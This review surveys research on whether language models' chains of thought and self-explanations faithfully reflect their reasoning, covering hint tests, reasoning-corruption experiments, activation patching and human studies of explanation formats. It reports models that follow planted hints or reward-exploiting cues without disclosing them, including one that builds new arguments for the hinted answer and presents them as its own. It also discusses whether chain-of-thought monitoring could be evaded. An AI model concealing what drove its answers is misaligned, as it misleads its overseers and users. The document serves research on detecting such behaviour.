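A prover gives the same verdict on an argument whether or not the model used that argument to reach its answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model chooses "to be helpful" over "to take credit" as the motive, and explains that staying late is generous. If adding one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stays late, switches the answer to "to take credit", that word must have caused the switch, because nothing else in the question changed. A faithful explanation would therefore mention the secrecy. An explanation that people often want credit for extra work could sound just as reasonable, but it would leave out the detail that changed the answer.

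Researchers use "faithfulness" for two properties that need separate tests. Cheah and colleagues call an explanation explanatorily faithful if it reflects how the model decided, and causally faithful if the answer depends on it. An explanation written after the answer can be explanatorily faithful but not causally faithful. The reverse can happen with a chain of thought, if the model follows its written steps to the answer but leaves out a hint that led it to write them.

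### Cutting or corrupting the chain of thought

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a chain of thought by damaging the chain, much as ERASER removes marked words from a text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in four ways in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a large language model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a people called the Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of all Huhulians have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its chain of thought, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67%.

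| Change to the chain | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | Whether the model had already settled on its answer | The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | The same | Almost the same ranking of the eight sets |
| Replace it with rows of dots | Whether extra computation alone improves the answer | No gain in accuracy |
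| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | Whether the exact wording carries hidden information | Similar accuracy |

The model could correctly answer 82–96% of the science questions without a chain of thought, so it had little need for one. But the gain in accuracy from a chain did not reliably indicate how much the model used it. For one set of logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the model's answers depended on the chain more than they did for any other set except algebra.

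If damaging the chain changes the answer, the model was using the text, but this doesn't show that the text records how the model would have reached the answer by itself. A chain can also influence a model that didn't write it. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) gave models chains of thought from other models, after removing any explicit statement of the answer. On medical calculations, the rate at which different models gave the same answer rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of the shared answers were wrong.

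If damaging the written reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used the text, or it may have repaired the damage. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to separate these cases by altering one step of a correct solution, deleting everything after it, and having the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, the altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths, 22.3% on exam questions in many subjects, and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Changing numbers in harder arithmetic led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. Jia and Mu conclude that models rely more on the written chain as tasks become harder for them.

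The other continuations, which avoided a wrong answer, were much harder to classify. Depending on its instructions, the judging model classified Gemma as silently ignoring the error in 4.0% to 89.2% of these cases, and as correcting it in most of the rest.

Even a silent recovery is weak evidence that the model would ignore its own reasoning. The model can still read the question, so if the chain has a 7 where the question has a 3, the model can use the 3. On hard questions, more of the original correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which any disturbance could change. Both effects would make reliance on the chain appear to rise with difficulty, so the real trend may be less steep than measured.

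### Planting a hint

A hint test checks whether a model's explanation mentions an influence that the researchers control. The model answers a question twice, once with an added hint such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If it switches to D with the hint, the hint was probably the reason.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known results in 2025, using six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were, if anything, longer than the others. Models that had learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

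*Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports a better result for DeepSeek-R1, which described the influence of the professor's supposed opinion 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young tested the six kinds of hint on 12 models with downloadable weights and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models were least likely to acknowledge hints that presented an option as their own earlier answer (35.5%).

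These rates also depend on the method used to judge whether a response acknowledges the hint. Three methods applied to the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the hidden thinking but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. Young takes this difference as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, but some of it may be due to length, since final answers are usually much shorter than the thinking.

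An explanation that mentions a planted hint may still leave out other influences. One that omits the hint is incomplete, though the reasons it gives may still have contributed to the answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint could cause one badly illogical step, or could slightly bias many steps that each look sound. In the second case, the model may have used every sentence it wrote. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and estimates how much of the hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. For Qwen-3-32B, the estimate was negative when the hint was in the question's metadata, so the chain of thought seems to have weakened the hint's effect, even though it almost never mentioned the hint on one of the two datasets.

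A test that counts only the hints that worked has another weakness, because a model could pass it by mentioning every hint. Cheah and colleagues instead measure the correlation between whether an added word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. If *a* words changed the answer and appear in the explanation, *b* changed it but don't appear, *c* appear but had no effect, and *d* neither appear nor had an effect, the correlation is:

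φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

Suppose 50 of 100 added words changed the answer. If the explanations mention 40 of those and 10 of the other 50, φ is (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / 2,500 = 0.6. If they mentioned all 100 words, φ would be 0.

Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward two small models for mentioning a word only if it had changed the answer. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on datasets the models hadn't trained on. After training on random words, Llama3.1-8B also became somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but Qwen3-8B did not. In a separate experiment, models learned to predict about equally well which words would change their answers, but still left those words out of their explanations. The reward depended only on whether the explanation mentioned the word, so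 an explanation could include "secretly" without giving it as the reason.

### Hints that take some working out

A model can follow the professor's hint without any calculation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) compared hints of this kind with hints that the model had to decode, such as a sum whose result pointed to an option. If a model can't do the sum without writing it down, it can't follow the hint without leaving evidence in its written reasoning. Emmons and colleagues found this pattern in Gemini models in 2025, and Dhoot and colleagues tested for it in eleven models from six families.

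The test used only questions that each model answered correctly at least half the time. The score is the share of questions on which the model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint, minus the share on which it gave that answer when it had no hint. For simple hints, the score ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints, but its reasoning nearly always mentioned them.

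The result fits the idea that difficult calculations have to appear in the text, but Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that a model may be less likely to follow a hint once it reasons about it explicitly. The figures for commercial models may be less reliable, because GPT-5.5, for example, may have mentioned some hints in its raw chain of thought that the summary available to developers left out.

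Models also differ in what they can do without writing out their reasoning. Written reasoning greatly improved most of the models' ability to decode hints based on multi-digit multiplication, but it added at most 12 points for Claude Opus 4.8. A hint that forces one model to write out its reasoning may therefore not force another to do so. Yet models usually mentioned even the hints that they could have decoded without writing. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training encourages these mentions, and warn that they could disappear if developers penalize models for what a monitor finds in their reasoning.

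A model that follows fewer hints may also be less open about the ones it follows. Dhoot and colleagues tested OLMo-3, a model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. After training on worked examples, it followed hints most often but also most openly. It often derived the correct answer, noted the conflict with the hint, and gave the hinted answer anyway. After training on preferred responses, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct a new argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. Readers would probably prefer the later version's explanations, even though they hide more of the hint's influence.

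### Changing the numbers inside the model

Editing a chain of thought changes the text the model reads, while activation patching keeps the text the same and replaces some of the numbers that represent it inside the network with numbers from another run. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared the two methods in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, using puzzles that the model couldn't have memorized because they were about invented names. Each puzzle required two to six lookups, and the model wrote down each result.

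For every step, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane prepared a second version of the puzzle in which that step led to a different name and therefore a different, known final answer. They then copied the internal representation of the new name into the original run, at the place where the model had written the old one. With Qwen3-4B, this produced the predicted answer 76.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they copied it to a random place. Replacing the name in the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time.

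They conclude that editing the text overstates how much the model relies on its steps. The real overstatement may be smaller than the 11-point gap, because patching has limits too. Even when they patched the original fact in the puzzle and let the model redo its reasoning, the answer changed only 83% of the time.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its written steps less as the puzzles got longer. The figure fell from 68.4% for puzzles with two lookups to 29.7% for those with six. Jia and Mu found the opposite trend, with more use of written steps on harder exam questions, but a longer series of lookups is a different kind of difficulty.

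Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, used patching to ask whether a model bypasses its chain of thought. They replaced the internal states at the chain's positions with states from a run that had no chain, and measured how far this lowered the log-probability of the reference answer. They then did the same at random positions outside the chain. If the two drops are *C* and *R*, the score for one layer of the network is:

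mediation score = (*C* − *R*) / (*C* + *R*), or 0 if *R* is larger or both drops are tiny

For example, drops of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Most of the models tested scored far lower, with averages across layers between 0 and 0.12. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which had special training in reasoning, scored 0.082, while the larger phi-4 scored 0.007.

Qwen3-4B scored zero in every layer, although the same model used about three quarters of its written steps in the puzzles. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues worked mainly with StrategyQA, whose yes/no questions a model can sometimes answer from memory, whereas it could solve the puzzles only from the facts provided. A low score also doesn't prove that the model bypassed the chain, because it may have read the chain in an early layer and moved the information elsewhere. Patching the chain's positions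 in a later layer would then have no effect.

Researchers can make a more detailed comparison when they can trace how a model reached one answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This shows that the model was using the information, which a probe's success alone would not establish.

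If the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, the explanation would have matched this path. It would still have been incomplete, because the tracing also found a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. If tracing finds no sign of a stated step, the model may not have used it, or the method may have missed it. Jia and Mu note that this kind of tracing can distinguish real reasoning from rationalization, but takes a lot of work and covers only individual examples.

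### Answering sub-questions separately

Explanations often leave out influences on the model's answer, and one remedy is to keep those influences away from the reasoning. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using a model related to Claude 1.3. One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons with the whole conversation available. In their alternative, it answers "When was the band The Shins formed?" (1996) and "When was the band Paramore formed?" (2004) in separate contexts that exclude the rest of the conversation. It then receives the original question with both answers and chooses its final answer.

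In another version, the model wrote and answered the sub-questions in one context. The results are for 1,200 questions from four datasets, including HotpotQA and StrategyQA.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake (%) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
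| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Change in accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |

Answering sub-questions in separate contexts gave the best result on all three faithfulness measures, but accuracy was 4.2 points lower than with a chain of thought. Some sub-questions didn't make sense without the rest of the conversation, and the model didn't reliably rewrite them to stand alone. Accuracy was still higher than the 79.7% the model reached when it answered directly after a few examples.

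The sub-question format had mixed effects when the model answered all the sub-questions in a single context. Its answers became much more sensitive to inserted mistakes, but the user's wrong suggestion did more damage than with an ordinary chain of thought. The suggestion lost much of its influence only when the model answered the sub-questions in separate contexts that left it out. Radhakrishnan and colleagues never found an explanation that mentioned the suggestion, so the separate contexts reduced its influence without making the explanations more open about it.

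The experiment used one model from 2023, and the gains it found may not carry over to current reasoning models. A reasoning model could write a hidden chain of thought for each sub-question and another before the final choice. The list of sub-questions and answers would then be only part of the text that led to the final choice.

A required structure restricts what a model writes, but not how it chooses an answer. The model could choose "Yes" first and then write a decomposition or tree that leads to it. The step-by-step version of ProofWriter is more likely to be faithful because each new fact becomes part of the input for the next step. Other systems have the model translate a question into a program and take the program's output as the answer. The program does produce the answer, but it doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did.

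Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure the gap between stated structure and actual dependence. They draw a graph of which earlier steps each step needs as support, then estimate how much all the earlier steps help the model predict it. Any help from steps outside the stated support counts as unfaithful:

unfaithful share = dependence on steps outside the stated support / total dependence on earlier steps

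If the earlier steps provide 2 bits of information about the next one, and the stated support accounts for 1.5 of them, the unfaithful share is 0.25. When this share was high for the final answer, the model tended to be less certain, but it wasn't consistently more likely to be wrong. A correct answer with a well-formed graph can therefore depend on something the graph doesn't show. But some of the extra dependence may be harmless, because an unrelated sentence can help predict the wording of the next one without affecting the reasoning.

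### When the tests disagree

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, applied two faithfulness tests to explanations from four models on six datasets. The tests gave conflicting results for about half of the explanations. One test averages three scores, one of which measures whether the model changes its answer when it rewrites the explanation to support another option. The other test makes a small edit to the explanation so that it supports a different answer, then gives the edited version to the model in a new session. If the model switches to that answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. Pal and colleagues' results suggest that a model may switch simply because the edited text is persuasive.

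The cut-off between "faithful" and "unfaithful" probably explains part of the disagreement. Dhaini and colleagues counted only the top quarter of the averaged scores in each dataset as faithful. If the other test passed 75% of the explanations, the two tests would disagree on at least half of them, even if they ranked every explanation in the same order. But the direction of the disagreement differed between datasets, so the choice of test can change which dataset's explanations look more faithful.

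A test can also rank models in the wrong order. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compares several proposed scores on two models, whose expected order was based on how openly they disclosed influences. The models differed significantly on every score, but one score, based on blocking attention, ranked them in the opposite order.

*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the disagreement by training models to do better on one test and checking whether they improved on others. One test makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checks whether the answer changes. Training for this test improved results on the tests that alter or analyse the text in 47 of 55 comparisons. Training for one way of damaging the chain improved results for another less reliably, in 45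 of 72 comparisons on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on a set of logic questions.

Some of these tests require opposite behavior. A model passes the inserted-mistake test if its answer changes and the rewording test if its answer stays the same. Training that only made a model more sensitive to any change in its chain of thought would therefore improve its score on the first test and lower its score on the second.

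## How well people check and use each format

Unlike the tests so far, studies with readers can show whether an explanation helps the person reading it. They measure whether people find errors in the reasoning, whether they can predict what the model will answer next, and how well informed they feel. A format can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Finding planted errors

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 undergraduates check solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats, decided whether each was correct, and named the faulty step if it wasn't. Nine of the ten solutions each contained a different kind of planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a unit conversion mistake.

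The plain version was ordinary step-by-step text. The interactive text version showed similar steps one at a time, the code version presented them as pseudo-code, and the graph version showed quantities as nodes connected by operations.

| Format | Correct verdicts (%) | Faulty step found (%) | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive graph | 85.6 | 85.2 | 57.9 |
| Interactive code | 82.5 | 80.1 | 60.1 |
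| Interactive text | 80.6 | 79.3 | 59.5 |
| Plain text | 73.5 | 66.1 | 64.7 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on both accuracy measures, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying mistake, though the pairwise comparisons have their own figures.

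The verdicts are hard to interpret because a student who marked every solution "incorrect" would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the study also gives little information about how often students reject correct solutions. Finding the faulty step is better evidence, since nobody can do that reliably by always giving the same verdict.

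The graph's structure may explain only part of its advantage over plain text, because the interactive versions also had a side panel with the problem and a summary of its key numbers, a consistent colour for each quantity, and buttons for moving through the steps. The interactive text version had all of these without a graph, and it beat plain text by 7.1 points in verdicts and 13.2 in finding the faulty step, compared with 12.1 and 19.1 for the graph. The graph itself may have added the remaining 5 or 6 points, but these could be due to chance. A graph without the panels, colours and buttons would have been a useful comparison.

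In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested structured explanations without interactive controls, but did not include a graph. GPT-5 answered maths, logic and HotpotQA questions in six formats. They kept only the questions it answered correctly in all six, then planted an error in some of the explanations. In this part of the study, each of the 50 participants judged one problem in every format.

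| Format | Planted errors located (%) | False alarms on correct reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.5 | 7.7 |
| Sub-questions, answered in order | 90.5 | 20.8 |
| Chain of thought chosen by majority vote | 73.2 | 12.5 |
| Direct answer | 60.0 | 12.5 |
| Plan, followed by solution | 57.1 | 19.2 |
| General template, filled in for the problem | 52.2 | 17.4 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that simple chains of thought support checking better than more structured formats, but their evidence is weak. Each format received only about 50 judgements, split between correct and faulty reasoning. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% are consistent with 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24, a difference of three answers. The majority-vote format is also a chain of thought, with a note of how many other attempts agreed, yet people located far fewer errors in it, so either the note has a large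 effect or the figures are very noisy.

The comparison wasn't quite even, either. Only the sub-question and template formats contained planted errors for HotpotQA, so people using the other formats didn't have to find errors in those questions. Each person also saw one problem six times, so an early version could reveal the mistake in a later one. Still, the study gives no sign that dividing an explanation into labelled parts is enough to help people check it.

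### Missing steps and answers that readers can't check

School maths has definite answers, so anyone who can do the sums can find a wrong one. Commonsense explanations are harder to check because they depend on unstated knowledge and allow exceptions. The closest evidence comes from *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which used everyday moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text. A model judged the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable and explained why in prose. Each of 800 participants saw one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

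People flagged 69.0% of the explanations with a planted contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also flagged 15.5% of the explanations with no planted error. Some may have noticed a missing step without regarding it as an "error", so 39.4% could underestimate how often people noticed one. The study didn't compare formats, but the result fits the earlier example of the couple on the park bench, where a judge could easily overlook the missing premise in prose.

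Readers may also have to decide whether to trust an answer they cannot check. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a difficult engineering entrance exam. Each of five groups of 25 people judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong. In the table, the share of wrong answers accepted is calculated from the paper's other two figures.

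| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct verdicts overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9 | 53 | 53.8 |
| Full chain of thought | 76.0 | 55 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the chain | 64.6 | 52 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0 | 58 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 47 | 60.4 |

Like an e-SNLI explanation, the argument for the answer is written to justify an answer already chosen. It made people more willing to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Arguments on both sides were the only addition that clearly made people less willing to accept wrong answers.

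Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But people judged the same share of answers correctly with the full chain of thought, mainly because they accepted more right answers. The two-sided version is preferable if accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake. With about 200 judgements per group, even the best format's lead over the bare answer could be due to chance.

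### Correcting and diagnosing a model's reasoning

An explanation can also help a reader tell a model how to improve its answer. In 2023, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, in *What if you said that differently?*, compared five formats for this purpose:

- sentences copied from a passage, with pronouns explained
- an "annotated report" of quotations, each followed by an inference
- a procedure built from a few fixed operations
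- a list of sub-questions
- a tree of yes/no questions

GPT-3.5 wrote an explanation in each format and then answered from the explanation alone. When an explanation had led to a wrong answer, people commented on it without revealing the right answer. The model then revised its explanation and answered again.

On general reading questions, comments on the copied sentences led to a correct answer 29.7% of the time, compared with 36.5–38.6% for the other four formats, of which the procedure was narrowly the best. On medical questions, the procedure was the worst, at 8.7%, and the annotated report was the best, at 20.4%. One medical question was whether a lack of vitamin D contributes to a joint disease, and a participant objected that the study in the passage had no control group. This objection is easy to add to an inference written in prose, but hard to express as an operation such as "extract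 relevant sentences".

The best format for corrections therefore depended on the kind of mistake. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, though, and a newer model might incorporate the same comments equally well in any format.

The first difficulty with a long chain of thought is finding the mistake. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, an interface that flags possible errors and links each step to its premises. In one session, a mathematics student started from the final answer of a 97-step solution and followed the red links back to a subtraction mistake, where the model had borrowed from the thousands digit without reducing it.

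The program that flags errors found an average of 80.1% of them, but only 30.6% of its flags were correct, so users have to reject most of them. The 16 people who tried ReasonDiag rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors and 5.44 for showing how errors spread. One said that when many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps were connected. Nobody did the same tasks with plain text, so the ratings don't show that the interface improved accuracy.

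### Predicting the model's next answer

Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer to a related question. The predictor sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts its answer to a follow-up, with and without the explanation:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

This can expose an explanation that is convincing but misleading. In the earlier laptop example, the model's explanation cited Aristotle's death, but its answer relied on the pairing of an ancient name with a gadget. Suppose the follow-up question is whether Hero of Alexandria described a steam-powered device, which he did. A reader who believes the explanation will expect the model to answer Yes based on the dates, but it will answer No.

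Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's explanations of its answers to StrategyQA questions help people predict its answers to follow-up questions. They told 28 volunteers to predict the model's answer, even if they thought it was wrong. Accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. The gain was largest, at 6 points, when the follow-up added relevant facts to the original question. When GPT-3.5 wrote the follow-ups, explanations lowered accuracy by 2 points.

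The volunteers' comments suggest why the gains were small. Explanations helped when they gave a criterion that also applied to the follow-up. When the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover, people had no basis for predicting the model's answer. A persuasive detail could also mislead them. One volunteer reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, the model would answer that police officers are in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how explanations can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

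When language models made the predictions, they gained far more than people did. The average gain was about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, and it differed little between chains of thought and explanations written after the answer. But on the questions that people also judged, the models' predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. That is weak agreement for yes-or-no answers, so a model's gain is a poor estimate of what a person would gain.

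The same caution applies to *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a second study by the same researchers, which used only models as predictors. It compared written explanations with verbalised attributions, which turn the most influential parts of a passage into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences." Three small models answered 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about one passage. GPT-5-mini then tried to predict each model's exact answer to the second question in each pair.

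| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models (points) |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Whole sentences were much more useful than single words, and making an attribution more fluent removed most of its value. Llama's chains of thought raised accuracy by 24.0 points when the predictor was judging Llama, and by an average of 18.2 points when it was judging the other two models. Most of the gain must therefore come from information about the passage, not from anything particular to Llama.

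A chain can even reveal the second answer. In one example, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the chain already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention this office. The predictor then correctly predicts that the model will give no answer, but has gained little information about how the model chose its first answer.

Other work with models as predictors gives conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations improved predictions for every model it evaluated, and that models' explanations of themselves revealed things an outside observer couldn't know. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five predictors. After the models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones,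 because the explanations confidently, and often wrongly, described which changes would alter the answer. The difference between the two papers' results may be due to their tasks.

### Guessing which step influenced a later one

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a long chain of thought led the model to a particular step. They deleted one sentence at a time from chains written by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence. Readers then had to pick the one influential sentence out of four, with the start of the rewritten sentence as a hint.

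The 80 readers answered correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. No reader reached 50%, and those who took longer did no better. On the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same answer, that answer was correct only 40% of the time. Readers did better with DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than with Qwen-3 (20.9%).

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model later writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice for the earlier sentence that led to this one is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without that remark the model starts planning what to find first. A reader might naturally choose the sentence that repeats the numbers from the problem, but the model can do without it because the problem already gives the distance.

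This shows that readers are poor at predicting what a model would have written next, but they may still understand the argument. The sentence with the numbers does support the statement about 60 metres, even if the model could have found the figure elsewhere. In another problem, the target sentence divides 16 by 4, while the rewritten one begins to work out 25% of 16 as a decimal. This counts as a change in meaning, although both calculations should give 4. Readers need to predict such changes if they are trying to explain the model's behaviour, but not if they are only checking the maths.

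### Feeling informed

People's impressions of a format sometimes match how well they do with it. Zhou and colleagues' participants rated the interactive graph highest for understanding and for spotting errors, though each person rated only the format they had used. Participants in Lim and colleagues' study rated chains of thought easiest to understand and most reliable. But the plan followed by a solution got the most votes overall, 13 of 50, even though people located only 57.1% of the planted errors in it.

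A format that feels easy to use can also be less effective. Malaviya and colleagues' participants found copied sentences the easiest to comment on, but those comments were the least effective on general reading questions. When answers were correct, people generally found the annotated report among the easiest formats to understand and trust, and said they valued quotations and detailed reasoning most.

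In Park and colleagues' moral scenarios, people's trust in the model correlated strongly with whether they agreed with the verdict (r = 0.82). Confident wording made people less likely to notice errors but hardly changed how much they said they trusted the model, so a survey that asked only about trust would have missed this harm.

In Palod and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants rated chains of thought and their summaries as the least helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although the full chains tied for the most correct verdicts.

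Confidence and accuracy diverged most clearly in Hong and Roth's study with volunteers. When the volunteers saw GPT-4's explanations, their average confidence in predicting its answers rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose by only 2 points. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same question a second time.
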